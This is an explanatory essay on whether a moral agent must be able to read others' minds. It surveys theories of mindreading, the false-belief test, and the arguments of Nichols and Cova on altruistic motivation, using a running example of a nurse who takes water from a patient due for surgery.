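# Must a Moral Agent Understand Why Others Act?

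## What the claim says

A moral agent is a being that others can rightly hold responsible for what it does. Most adult humans are moral agents, but newborn babies and earthworms are not. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. One common answer is that a moral agent must be able to understand what others think, want, feel and intend. In *Morality without mindreading*, the philosopher Susana Monsó grants that this idea has intuitive appeal and breaks it into two requirements. A moral being must grasp that others have interests and that its own actions can affect their mental lives. Monsó argues against one form of the claim but accepts that another is probably right.

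A hospital visitor sees a nurse take a glass of water from a thirsty patient. The patient must fast before surgery and the nurse is keeping him safe, but the visitor does not know this. From what the visitor can see, the nurse could instead be punishing the patient for ringing his bell too often. Whether the visitor should step in depends on why the nurse took the glass. The visitor should leave it alone if the nurse is protecting the patient, but give it back or get help if the nurse is tormenting him.

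### Agents, subjects and patients

On the standard conception described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026), a moral agent is one that others can hold morally responsible for its actions and omissions, and can praise or blame when the circumstances call for it. Moral responsibility requires more than causing something to happen. A nurse who trips and knocks over a glass has caused the spill, but nobody would ordinarily blame the nurse for it.

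A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, the philosopher Mark Rowlands (2012) defines it as a being with interests that others ought to consider in decisions that affect it. In this sense, the man in the bed, the nurse and the visitor are all moral patients. Most humans are both moral agents and moral patients, but a baby is only a patient.

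Rowlands adds the category of moral subject, for a being that at least sometimes acts from moral motives, whether or not anyone can hold it responsible. To show that someone can have a motive without being responsible for it, Rowlands imagines a husband whose wife has secretly hypnotised him to feel an irresistible desire to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud". The desire is a real motive, and together with his belief that the thing in the cupboard is a mop, it makes him mop. He deserves no praise for the clean floor, though, because the desire is outside his control. Rowlands holds that a being can likewise have a moral motive without being responsible for it. Monsó gives the example of a child who bullies others: the behaviour is morally bad, even if the child is too young to blame. A "moral" motive in this sense can be a bad one, such as malice, as well as a good one, such as compassion.

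Some philosophers doubt the distinction between moral subjects and moral agents. Philosophers also use the term "moral agent" in different ways. In *Ape Autonomy?*, Kristin Andrews (2013) counts young children as limited moral agents, while accepting that they are not responsible for everything they do.

### Mindreading and the false-belief test

In this literature, mindreading means attributing beliefs, desires, intentions or feelings to others. It is also called theory of mind, a term from the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They chose the word "theory" because nobody observes mental states directly and because attributing them lets us predict behaviour. Researchers dispute whether people use anything like a theory when they attribute mental states.

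People can often predict what others will do without mindreading. A visitor who comes every evening learns that the nurse clears the trays at six, and can expect the same tomorrow without thinking about what the nurse believes. Andrews argues that adults mostly predict one another from past behaviour, personality, mood, stereotypes and similarity to themselves, and consider beliefs and desires only when these don't work.

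A visitor who sees a nurse take water from a thirsty patient can't rely on familiar patterns of behaviour to predict what the nurse will do next. Suppose the visitor attributes to the nurse a belief that the patient has an operation in the morning and a desire to keep him safe. The visitor can then expect the nurse to refuse him orange juice too, and to bring the water back if the surgeon cancels, even without having seen a nurse do either before. A visitor who attributes spite instead will expect the nurse to withhold the water even if the operation is cancelled, and perhaps to take the man's blanket next. Andrews accepts that in some strange situations people can predict behaviour only by attributing beliefs, but adds that they have to explain the odd behaviour before they can predict from the explanation.

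It can be hard to tell from the outside which method a creature is using. Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee called Sarah short films of a person in a cage struggling to reach bananas. After each film they offered her two photographs, one showing a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. She may have been completing a sequence familiar from her own life. She may have understood what the person wanted and picked what she would have done herself. Or she may have attributed to the person both a purpose and the knowledge of how to achieve it. Premack and Woodruff favoured the last explanation but acknowledged that this experiment could not settle the question.

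The false-belief test deals with part of the problem. The test-taker knows the truth and must predict what someone with a false belief will do, so an answer based on what the test-taker knows will be wrong. The best-known version comes from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, which adapted a method that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had published two years before. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes away. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

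A child who takes account of what Sally believes will point to the basket rather than to the box, where the marble really is. The researchers also asked where the marble really was and where it had been in the beginning, to check that the children had followed the story and remembered it. Every child answered both questions correctly. Of the 27 typically developing children, aged three to five, 23 also passed the question about Sally, both in the first round and in a second one with a new hiding place. Most of the autistic children, who were the study's main focus, did not. The result fits later work by Leslie (1994), which puts the age at which children understand such stories at about four.

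Leslie (2000) notes that to predict what Sally will do, the child has to consider both her desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. The belief is harder because the child must understand it as Sally's representation of the world, which may be true or false. Philosophers and psychologists call this metarepresentation. The test is therefore demanding, but it is also narrow, because a child who fails it may still know that Sally wants her marble.

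Suppose the nurse confuses two beds and takes a man's glass of water in the false belief that he is due for surgery. A visitor who did not understand that people can have false beliefs could see that the man needs water, but could not explain why a kind nurse is taking it away.

### The patient's thirst and the nurse's reason

People also respond to one another through feeling, and "empathy" is the usual word for several ways of doing so. The simplest is emotional contagion, in which a person comes to feel an emotion that someone else shows, without necessarily attributing it to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* gives examples such as a person who starts to panic in a panicking crowd and a newborn who cries on hearing another newborn cry. The newborn probably cannot yet tell its own distress from the other's.

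Affective empathy is being moved by what another person feels, with some awareness that the feeling is theirs. A hospital visitor may share a patient's misery, or may feel concern for him without sharing it, which many writers call sympathy. Both responses are directed at the patient, whereas a visitor who is merely upset by the scene and would feel better after leaving feels what psychologists call personal distress.

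Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, by whatever route. Someone who reads that a stranger has been diagnosed with depression can infer that the stranger is sad without feeling anything, and that inference is cognitive empathy. Cognitive empathy is another name for mindreading, unlike emotional contagion. Zaki et al. (2016) use the terms "mentalizing" and "experience sharing" for much the same contrast that other psychologists draw between cognitive and affective empathy.

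The feelings and inferences described so far have been about the man in the bed. Understanding why the nurse acts is a different task from understanding what the patient feels or wants, but writers on morality often treat the two as one. The psychologists Kurt Gray, Liane Young and Adam Waytz, whom Monsó quotes, locate the essence of morality in "the combination of harmful intent and painful experience", which joins the intent of the person who acts with the pain of the one who suffers. In the opening statement of the claim, Monsó mentions only the interests and mental lives of those affected by an action. Andrews, by contrast, defines theory of mind as understanding that people act for reasons, and that their beliefs and desires drive what they do.

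The patient's thirst shows in his face and in the way he reaches for the glass, but the nurse's reason is harder to understand. The visitor has to attribute to the nurse a belief about tomorrow's operation and a desire for the patient's safety, neither of which is visible, and then see how together they made taking the glass seem right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy similarly distinguishes recognising that someone is afraid, or is reaching for an object, from understanding behaviour through the agent's reasons. It adds that understanding behaviour through reasons is more complex and involves quite different areas of the brain.

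The difference matters in practice, because a visitor who understood only the patient's thirst would hand the water back and might endanger him. Andrews describes a similar everyday case. People may disapprove of a poor mother who lives on fast food, then change their minds when they learn that she can't afford nutritious food for the whole family and is leaving it for her children.

The visitor could also learn what to do about the water from a card over the bed reading "nil by mouth", without thinking about the nurse's mind. But the visitor would still not know what to think of the nurse, who might have taken the glass out of spite without ever looking at the card.

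### Four versions of the claim

The claim that moral agents need mindreading comes in at least four versions, each of which fits into a conditional sentence.

- Motive version: if a being acts from a moral motive, then it can attribute mental states to others.
- Self-government version: if a being acts for its own reasons and foresees the effects of its acts on others, then it can attribute mental states.
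- Judgement version: if a being is a moral agent, then it can judge conduct, and so can attribute mental states to those whose conduct it judges.
- Accountability version: if others can rightly hold a being responsible, then it can grasp their demands and their responses to what it does.

On the ward, the motive version concerns whether anyone could wish to help a thirsty man, as the visitor does, without attributing thirst to him. The self-government version concerns the visitor's ability to consider that wish before acting on it, and to foresee what a drink would do to the man. The judgement version concerns the verdict on the nurse as kind, cruel or merely mistaken. For the accountability version, suppose the visitor hands back the glass and the nurse is furious. The nurse's anger is an example of what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, responses such as resentment,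 gratitude and guilt by which people hold one another responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these attitudes are responses to the good or ill will behind an act. The accountability version requires that the visitor be able to understand the anger as a complaint about what the visitor did, and not just as a loud noise.

The versions differ in how much they rule out. Monsó explains that on Rowlands's definitions, every moral agent is also a moral subject. So if the motive version is true, a being without mindreading is neither. The judgement and accountability versions allow such a being to be a moral subject that acts from compassion, for example, even though nobody can properly praise it. The self-government version needs a further premise to rule out moral agency, that a moral agent must direct its own conduct and know what its actions will do to others. An animal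 that comforted its companions with no idea of what they felt would count against the motive version but not the other three.

All four state necessary conditions, and showing that two things regularly go together does not establish that one is necessary for the other. Monsó reviews evidence that human moral judgement relies heavily on mindreading. Children with more developed mindreading tend to do better on moral reasoning tasks, adults give great weight to intentions when they judge an act, and brain areas associated with mindreading are often active during moral judgement. Monsó accepts this as a contingent fact about human beings. But even if every moral act by a human involved mindreading, a different kind of creature might still be able to act morally without it. Most people read with their eyes, but braille shows that reading does not require sight. Similarly, a single possible being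 with moral motives and no mindreading would refute the motive version, even if no such being has ever lived.

The conditionals also concern what a being can do, which may differ from what it does on a given occasion. Another nurse might see a colleague holding the glass and walk on without thinking about anybody's beliefs, but that nurse is still able to wonder about them. Andrews makes a related point about the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that adults seldom consider reasons when they make moral judgements. The finding would refute a theory on which a moral agent must consider its reasons every time, but not one on which the agent need only be *able* to consider them.

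Understanding why others act could be necessary for moral agency without being sufficient. Mindreading is as useful for cruelty and fraud as it is for kindness. A nurse who withholds water out of spite has to know that the patient is thirsty and that the thirst bothers him, and a swindler needs a good idea of what the victim believes. A being could also pass the false-belief test easily and still lack something else that moral agency requires, such as control over its own impulses.

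## How people understand one another

The visitor on the ward can see the glass, the chart and the nurse's hand, but not the nurse's belief about tomorrow's operation. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people understand reasons like this one. Some think we infer them, some think we work them out by imagining ourselves in the other person's place, and some think we can often perceive them or simply ask. The disagreement matters for the claim that moral agents must understand why others act, because some kinds of understanding are much more demanding than others. If grasping the nurse's reason takes a concept of belief, then a moral agent who must grasp it needs that concept too. Very young children and some animals may meet the requirement if something simpler is enough.

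### Inferring reasons from a theory

Until the 2000s, most philosophers of mind thought that people understand one another by using a theory, by simulating the other person, or both. Adam Morton named the idea that people use a theory "theory-theory" in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), he wanted to stress that this idea is itself a theory, not an obvious truth.

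Theory-theorists hold that people know a set of general principles connecting what others perceive, believe, want and do. The knowledge is tacit, like a native speaker's knowledge of grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives two examples, which in simpler words are:

- Sight: if a person with working eyes looks at an object in good conditions, then, other things being equal, the person sees it.
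- Decision: if a person wants outcome G and believes that doing A will bring about G, then, other things being equal, the person will decide to do A.

Suppose the visitor notices the nurse looking at the patient's chart. The visitor can infer from the principle about sight that the nurse has seen the note about an operation in the morning. People usually believe what they read on hospital charts, so the nurse believes that the patient is having an operation. Nurses usually want their patients to be safe, and know that drinking just before surgery is dangerous. A nurse with those beliefs and that desire will take the water away, according to the principle about decisions.

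The visitor can reason forwards in this way to predict what the nurse will do, or backwards from the missing glass to explain why the nurse took it. Reasoning backwards is harder because a spiteful nurse would have taken the glass too. The visitor needs further evidence, such as the look at the chart, to choose between the two explanations.

The best argument for theory-theory is that people can make sense of behaviour they have never seen before. Premack and Woodruff accepted that learned associations are enough in familiar situations, but argued that new situations require something more, just as nobody could understand new sentences by their similarity to old ones. A few general principles, like a few rules of grammar, cover an unlimited number of cases.

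The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think that each child builds a theory of mind much as a scientist would, by forming hypotheses about people and revising them in light of evidence. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, younger children who take a false-belief test consistently say that the person will look where the toy really is. Confused children would sometimes guess right, so the consistent error suggests that they are applying a mistaken theory.

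Children in North America and Europe also learn about the mind in a regular order. They learn first that people can want different things, then that people can believe different things, that a person can be ignorant of a fact, that a person can believe something false, and finally that a person can hide an emotion. Children in China, Japan and Singapore understand ignorance before they understand differences of belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science connects this difference with conversation at home, where Chinese parents talk more about knowing and American parents more about thinking. We would expect such variation if children learn about the mind from the evidence around them.

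Other theory-theorists give experience a smaller role. They believe that the core of the theory evolved as a specialised part of the mind, which needs only the right triggers to develop. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposes that people do have a specialised mechanism of this kind, but learn it from their culture, the way they learn to read.

The main difficulty for theory-theory is the qualification "other things being equal". A nurse who wants a patient to fast will still leave the glass where it is if someone in the next bed collapses. The visitor recognises this exception at once, along with countless others that nobody has written down. Cuzzolin (2026) raises a related objection in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, that it would be wasteful for people to store a very large number of theories about one another. Theory-theorists can answer that the same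 few principles apply to everyone, but they still have to explain how the visitor knows when the principles don't apply.

### Simulating the other person

Perhaps the visitor knows that the nurse will leave the glass because, in the nurse's place, the visitor would leave it too. Two philosophy papers from 1986, Robert Gordon's *Folk Psychology as Simulation* and Jane Heal's *Replication and Functionalism*, proposed that people understand others by using their own minds as models. The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out a detailed version of this idea in *Simulating Minds* (2006).

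On Goldman's account, the visitor first pretends to believe that the patient has an operation in the morning and to want him safe. The visitor then feeds these pretend states into the mechanism that normally makes the visitor's own decisions. Because the mechanism is running "off-line", it produces only a pretend decision to take the glass, and the visitor does not act on it. The visitor recognises by introspection that this state is a decision and attributes a decision of the same kind to the nurse. To explain something the nurse has already done, the visitor can try different beliefs and desires until some of them lead to the same act.

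The visitor doesn't need to know the principle about decisions, because the visitor's own decisions already follow it. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or build a model of the plane and test it.

Simulation theorists disagree about whether a person who simulates another needs a concept of belief. Goldman thinks so, because the last step is a judgement that the nurse is in a certain mental state. Gordon thinks this judgement is usually unnecessary. In his view, the visitor becomes the nurse in imagination, as an actor becomes a character, and so already represents the nurse's state of mind. To find out whether the nurse believes that the man is having an operation, the visitor only has to ask, from the nurse's point of view, "Is he having an operation?" If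 Gordon is right, a being could understand others fairly well without ever using the concept of belief.

Goldman's version also has a problem that Gordon's avoids. Because it makes understanding others depend on introspection, it implies that there could be creatures that know their own minds but cannot understand anyone else's. The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects that nobody has found any such creatures.

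One argument for simulation is that people already need the ability to make decisions, and reusing it to understand others requires less of the mind than storing a separate theory of how decisions work. Another argument comes from the mistakes people make. If people simulate others, they must first set their own beliefs aside, which takes effort, so we would expect them to sometimes fail. People do tend to assume that others know what they know, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. For example, a visitor who has read the chart may assume that the nurse has read it too.

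Research on disgust provides further evidence. In a brain-imaging study described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same brain area was especially active when people smelled something foul and when they watched videos of disgusted faces. Huntington's disease can damage the mechanism involved, and people with the disease have difficulty feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, although they still know what disgust is. This is what one would expect if people recognise disgust by simulating it. But these patients can recognise disgust from other visual evidence, so people must also have another method.

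The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulation is a form of theorizing. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and wonder what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on what I know about physics. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people resemble one another far more than they resemble bridges, so the visitor can reason as the nurse does without having any theory of reasoning.

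The reply accounts for the reasoning, but not for the choice of what to pretend. A visitor who had never heard that patients must fast before surgery could imagine being the nurse without finding the nurse's reason. Premack and Woodruff noticed this problem in 1978, pointing out that to choose as a three-year-old would, one must first know what a three-year-old knows. Heal also accepts that simulation works only for rational steps from one thought to another. To predict how a sedative will affect the patient's mood, the visitor needs to know about sedatives. For reasons like these, many philosophers now expect that people use both simulation and theory, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence does not yet show how much each contributes.

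### Seeing, asking and telling stories

Theory-theorists and simulation theorists both treat the visitor as a spectator who must work out what is going on in the nurse's mind. The philosophers Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi think this is the wrong place to start. They draw on phenomenology, a tradition that begins with careful description of experience, to argue that in everyday life people seldom have to work out hidden mental states from someone's behaviour.

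On their view, the visitor sees the patient's thirst in the way he reaches for the glass, and the nurse's determination in the way she moves it. The visitor can also join in. If the visitor reaches for the glass, the nurse may shake her head and hold it further away, and the visitor understands the refusal by responding to it. If the visitor is still puzzled, the simplest thing is to ask why the nurse took the water, and she will say that the patient is having an operation in the morning.

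The best argument for this view is that so much of our understanding comes from dealing with people and listening to them. Critics of theory-theory also complain that the false-belief test makes the child a spectator, because Sally is a doll and the child cannot ask her anything or play with her. The test may therefore reveal little about how well children understand the people they live with.

Theory-theorists can reply that people don't notice making these inferences because the inferences are unconscious. The nurse's belief about tomorrow also poses a problem, since it doesn't show in the nurse's face. Asking the nurse helps only if the visitor can trust the answer. A spiteful nurse could truthfully say that the man is having an operation and still have taken the glass to torment him. To suspect this, the visitor has to distinguish the reason the nurse gave from the nurse's actual motive.

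The philosopher Daniel Hutto, who has written with Gallagher, proposes in his narrative practice hypothesis that people learn to understand reasons for acting through stories. A parent reads to a child about Little Red Riding Hood, who goes up to the bed because she believes her grandmother is in it. The parent asks what the girl thinks, what the wolf wants and what will happen next. After many such stories, the child is familiar with how beliefs, desires, hopes and fears combine to produce actions. Years later, as a hospital visitor, the same person can fit the nurse into a story about someone who came on duty, read the surgical list and noticed a glass that should not have been there. For Hutto, a full explanation also includes the nurse's character, history and circumstances.

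Research on conversation supports the idea that children learn about minds from the way others talk. Deaf children of hearing parents miss much of what others say about thoughts and feelings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that they often don't reach milestones in understanding minds until adolescence, while hearing children reach them before starting school, though the delay is shrinking as more deaf children receive cochlear implants very young. Culture seems to matter too. When reading a picture book with their children, European and American mothers more often say that a bear is sad, while Chinese mothers more often mention the tears on his face.

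These findings don't show that children learn a skill from stories rather than a theory. A child who builds theories from evidence, as Gopnik and Wellman propose, would also fall behind if the evidence were missing. The philosophers Søren Overgaard and John Michael similarly object that Hutto's account can work only if children acquire a theory of mind from the stories, not just practical know-how.

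### Treating the other as rational

Dennett's own account, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), describes a strategy for predicting behaviour that requires no view about what goes on inside the nurse. The visitor assumes that the nurse is rational and works out what the nurse ought to believe, given what the nurse has had the chance to see and learn, and ought to want, given the nurse's needs and job. The visitor then predicts that the nurse will do whatever those beliefs and desires make it rational to do.

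The strategy works well for how little it requires. The visitor knows nothing about the nurse's brain but can still predict that the nurse will take the glass away. A chess player who knows nothing about a computer's program can likewise expect it to defend its queen. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful for calculating when a chair will tip over but can't be found by taking the chair apart.

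People are not always rational. A tired nurse may read the chart and then refill the patient's water jug out of habit, and a visitor who expects only rational behaviour will not predict this.

Dennett's view raises a deeper difficulty about the nurse's motive. He holds that there is often no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires a person has, beyond whatever best predicts the person's behaviour. If two nurses follow the fasting rule to the letter, one out of care and the other out of spite, Dennett can say that they would act differently if the surgeon cancelled the operation, because only the caring nurse would hurry back with the water. But if care and spite would lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation, Dennett cannot tell the nurses apart. People who praise one nurse and condemn the other usually assume that the two really differ, even if the difference never affects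 what they do.

### Understanding without the concept of belief

One-year-olds are far from passing the standard false-belief test, but they already have expectations about what others will do. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra attribute these expectations to what they call the teleological stance, which relates an action to a goal and to the physical circumstances. An infant taking this stance expects others to reach their goals by the most efficient route. Suppose a nurse walks round a trolley to reach the glass. The infant can understand the detour without attributing any belief about the trolley to the nurse, because the glass is the goal and the trolley is in the way. If someone removes the trolley, the infant will expect the nurse to walk straight to the glass.

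In an experiment that Gergely, Csibra and two colleagues published in 1995, twelve-month-olds watched a small circle on a screen jump over a barrier to reach a larger one. The researchers then took away the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it moved in a straight line, and psychologists usually treat longer looking as a sign of surprise. Andrews reports that Claudia Uller later got the same response from infant chimpanzees. Gergely's team concluded that human infants attribute goals and rationality, whereas Uller concluded more cautiously that chimpanzees understand agency.

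The teleological stance can both predict and explain an action. For example, the nurse walked round the trolley because it was in the way. But this explanation relies on where the trolley is, not where the nurse thinks it is, so it fails when the nurse is mistaken.

Some infants seem to recognize even mistaken beliefs. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) showed fifteen-month-olds an actor hiding a toy in a green box. The toy then moved to a yellow box, and in one version of the experiment the actor did not see it move. In that version, the infants looked longer when the actor reached into the yellow box. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that infants can represent false beliefs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this claim is contentious because later studies have produced contradictory results, and most researchers still think that children develop a theory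 of mind in the preschool years.

In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013), the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly suggest how the infants could succeed without a concept of belief. They propose that someone could keep track of others' beliefs, at least within limits, by representing a simple relation between a person, an object and a place, which they call registration. Roughly, a person registers an object at the place where they last encountered it, and will go there to look for it.

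Suppose a nurse leaves a glass on the windowsill, and a patient moves it to a table while the nurse is away. A toddler who keeps track of registrations will expect the nurse to go back to the windowsill for it. The toddler has predicted the effect of the nurse's false belief without thinking of the nurse as representing the world in a way that could be true or false, so the toddler has not used metarepresentation.

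The proposal would explain why children might pass tests that only measure where they look two or three years before they pass tests that ask them a question. Apperly and Butterfill think the minimal system is fast but inflexible, and that adults keep using it alongside a more sophisticated one. Other psychologists think infants have the full concept of belief from the start, and that three-year-olds fail the spoken test because it makes heavy demands on language, memory and self-control.

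A minimal theory of mind cannot explain mistakes about who or what something is. The nurse who confuses two beds, for example, takes water from a man who isn't due for surgery. The nurse can see the man and knows exactly where he is, and so registers him correctly, but is mistaken about which patient he is. An observer with only a minimal theory could predict where the nurse would look for the glass, but could not understand why the nurse had taken it from the wrong man.

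Chimpanzees may also understand others without fully grasping belief. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed recent experiments and concluded that chimpanzees understand what others see, know and intend, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Call and Tomasello describe this as a perception–goal psychology, in contrast to the belief–desire psychology of adult humans.

### Predicting is not explaining

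Theory-theorists have usually assumed that predicting and explaining an action are two uses of the same knowledge. If the visitor knows that the nurse wants the patient safe and believes the patient must fast, the visitor can predict that the nurse will take the glass away, or explain afterwards why the nurse took it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrews challenged this assumption in 2003.

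People can predict what someone will do without being able to explain why. A visitor who has learned that the nurse clears the trays at six may have no idea why the nurse does it then. Cuzzolin makes the same point about computer programs that use patterns in past movements to predict where a pedestrian will walk, but can't explain why the pedestrian is going there.

People can also explain an action they could not have predicted. A nurse who wants a patient to fast could take the glass, move it out of reach, or warn the patient and leave it where it is. The desire and the belief would explain any of these actions, but they aren't enough to predict which one the nurse will choose.

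Andrews holds a form of pluralism, on which attributing beliefs and desires is only one of many ways to understand people. The visitor may expect the nurse to take the glass because that is what nurses do before operations, because hospital rules require it, or because this nurse is strict. Pluralists say that people also think about minds to cooperate, justify what they have done and influence one another.

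Differences between cultures support the pluralists. In some societies, people explain actions mainly by the situation, character or supernatural forces. Many people in the Pacific say it is impossible or very hard to know what others think or feel. In Samoa, where people seem to talk about mental states less often than in Western countries, researchers have studied whether children begin to understand false beliefs at a different age. People in these societies evidently still live together and anticipate what their neighbours will do.

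Some philosophers accept all this but still treat theory of mind as central. They suggest that roles and stereotypes are useful largely because they indicate what people believe and want. A visitor who knows that someone is a nurse can infer that she has probably read the chart and wants the patient to recover. More radical pluralists treat prediction from roles as an independent and equally basic method.

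The radical view is plausible for prediction, since the visitor can learn what nurses do without considering what they think, but it is less convincing for explanation. "Nurses do that before operations" explains why an act was normal, and "that nurse is strict" explains why it was in character. The visitor could know both and still not know whether this nurse took this glass to protect the patient or to hurt him. To find that out, the visitor has to ask about the nurse's reason.

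### Making people easier to understand

The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think the other accounts overlook what people most often do when they talk about reasons. On their view, called mindshaping, everyday psychology serves mainly to make people behave in ways that others can understand, and only secondarily to discover what is already in their minds.

The process begins in training, when the nurse copies experienced colleagues, learns the rule about fasting from teachers and is embarrassed when someone points out a forgotten jug. By the end, the nurse acts much as other nurses do. The visitor has absorbed many of the same expectations about hospitals, so can predict the nurse's behaviour without much inference.

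Giving a reason also shapes what a person does next. When the visitor asks about the glass, the nurse replies that the patient has to fast. The nurse is then under pressure to act consistently with that reason, and ought to refuse the patient orange juice as well and bring back the water if the surgeon cancels the operation. If the nurse does neither, the visitor is entitled to complain, and will not just conclude that their prediction was wrong. McGeer writes that people do not deal with one another "as scientist to object", and she has extended this idea to blame.

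Countless combinations of beliefs and desires could lead a nurse to take a glass of water, and a visitor has only a few seconds and very little evidence to work out which one did. The task becomes manageable if mindshaping, through training and social pressure, has already made the nurse's beliefs, desires and habits similar to everyone else's. Zawidzki therefore thinks that successful mindreading depends on mindshaping.

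It is less clear that mindshaping can work without mindreading. To hold the nurse to the reason she gave, the visitor has to understand it as her reason and see what follows from it. Defenders can reply that the simplest kinds of shaping don't require this. A toddler can copy an adult, and an adult can correct a toddler's behaviour, before the toddler has any concept of belief. The practice of giving reasons could then develop out of these simpler habits. But shaping still could not deal with some cases. A spiteful nurse who has learned all the rules and always gives the approved reasons will look exactly like a kind one. A visitor who wonders about her real motives is trying to read her mind, and she has learned through training to hide those motives.

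If McGeer and Zawidzki are right, people don't have to understand others before they can take part in moral life. Children would come to understand reasons partly because adults already expect them to follow rules and explain themselves. Andrews likewise suggests that recognising social norms drives the development of theory of mind.

The accounts compare as follows.

| Account | What a person needs in order to understand others | Does it explain why someone acts, or only predict? |
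|---|---|---|
| Theory-theory | Concepts of belief and desire, and tacit principles about how they lead to action | Both |
| Simulation | A similar mind and the ability to pretend; Goldman adds introspection and concepts of mental states | Both, but only for rational steps of thought, according to Heal |
| Direct perception and interaction | Sensitivity to expressions and gestures, and language for asking questions | Explains visible feelings and aims; other reasons only if the person reveals them |
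| Narrative practice | Long experience of stories about why people act | Mainly explains |
| Intentional stance | The ability to work out what a rational agent would believe, want and do | Mainly predicts; its explanations do not identify inner causes |
| Teleological stance | A grasp of goals and physical circumstances | Both, unless the person is mistaken |
| Minimal theory of mind | A record of where others last encountered things | Mainly predicts, and only within limits |
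| Pluralism | Knowledge of habits, roles, traits and norms, and sometimes of beliefs and desires | Predicts in many ways; explaining a person's reason usually takes beliefs and desires |
| Mindshaping | The ability to learn shared norms and hold others to them | Makes people more predictable, and explains acts by reasons that people must live up to |

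## Caring about others

According to the motive version of the claim, a visitor can't have a moral motive for helping a thirsty patient without attributing a mental state to him, such as thirst or distress. The philosophers Shaun Nichols, Florian Cova and Timothy Nailer have each given an argument that leads to this conclusion. They don't require much mindreading for a moral motive, and all three think some animals may be capable of that much. Monsó argues that a creature could have a moral motive without any mindreading.

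### Helping when it is easier to leave

Emotional contagion offers a simple explanation of why one creature comforts another. Another's distress is unpleasant to be near, so the onlooker tries to stop it. Nichols compares the cries to bad music from a stereo. Someone who knows nothing about electronics can still try the knobs until the music stops, and an onlooker who knows nothing about minds could similarly try things until the crying stops. But the onlooker could also escape the crying by walking away, just as a listener can escape bad music by leaving the room.

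People often stay and help when they could leave. Nichols, in *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology*, describes a 1974 experiment in which participants passed a room where a man cried out in pain and pretended to have been knocked unconscious by an electric shock. All of them offered help when the man wasn't touching the equipment, and over 90% did when he was, although they might have got a shock themselves.

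The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues showed participants a video of a woman who was apparently receiving electric shocks as she worked through a series of trials. They led some participants to expect to watch only the first two trials, and others to expect to watch them all. After two trials, participants could offer to take over some of the woman's remaining trials. The researchers also varied how much participants felt for her, for example by showing them a questionnaire in which she seemed to share their opinions or disagree with them. Across a series of such studies, participants who felt little for the victim were much less likely to help if they could soon stop watching, while those who felt more for her helped just as often either way.

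Nichols (2001), in *Mindreading and the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Altruistic Motivation*, uses these findings to argue that altruism depends on mindreading. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People with an altruistic motive often help even when it would be easier to leave.
2. A creature that had only caught another's distress could end its own distress by leaving, so it would leave whenever that was easier than helping.
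3. An altruistic motive must therefore have a cause that stays with the helper after leaving.
4. The most plausible cause of this kind is a representation of the other as being in distress.
5. To represent another as being in distress is to attribute a mental state.
6. So altruistic motivation requires mindreading.

Nichols proposes that people have a Concern Mechanism, which takes in a thought such as "John is in pain" and produces a feeling that moves them to help John. The feeling might be a distinct emotion of sympathy or a second-hand version of John's distress. Walking away doesn't remove the feeling, because the person still knows that John is in pain.

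The Concern Mechanism requires less mindreading than Batson thought. Batson believed that helpers must imagine the situation from the other person's point of view, but toddlers comfort people before they can do this. Nichols cites a 13-month-old who offered a beloved doll to an adult who looked sad, apparently without realising that adults have little use for dolls. Nichols thinks the child did understand that the adult was distressed, because the child offered something comforting instead of experimenting, as people do with an unfamiliar stereo.

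Batson's experiments can't show what a creature without mindreading would do, because all the participants could read minds. Even those who felt little for the victim could presumably see that the victim was in pain, yet on average only about a third of them helped. Attributing distress is therefore not enough to make people help. Nichols suggests that most of those who didn't help also had some altruistic motive, but a stronger wish to avoid painful shocks. If so, the experiments show how strong people's altruistic motives are, but not whether those motives depend on attributing distress.

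### Caring about someone's interests

A man who visits his aunt in hospital only to secure his inheritance does something good for a bad reason. Cova (2013), in *Two Kinds of Moral Competence*, tries to say what it takes to act for a good one. In his view, which Monsó quotes, it takes someone who "actually cares about the person one is trying to help". The nephew fails this test, since he cares about the money. Cova's argument can be put like this:

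1. To act for morally good reasons is to act because one cares about the individual one is trying to help.
2. To care about an individual is to value that individual's interests for their own sake.
3. Nobody can value another's interests without understanding that the other has interests.
4. Understanding that someone has interests takes some theory of mind.
5. So acting for morally good reasons requires mindreading.

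Cova does not think moral agency also requires the ability to judge right and wrong, so he is willing to count some animals as moral agents.

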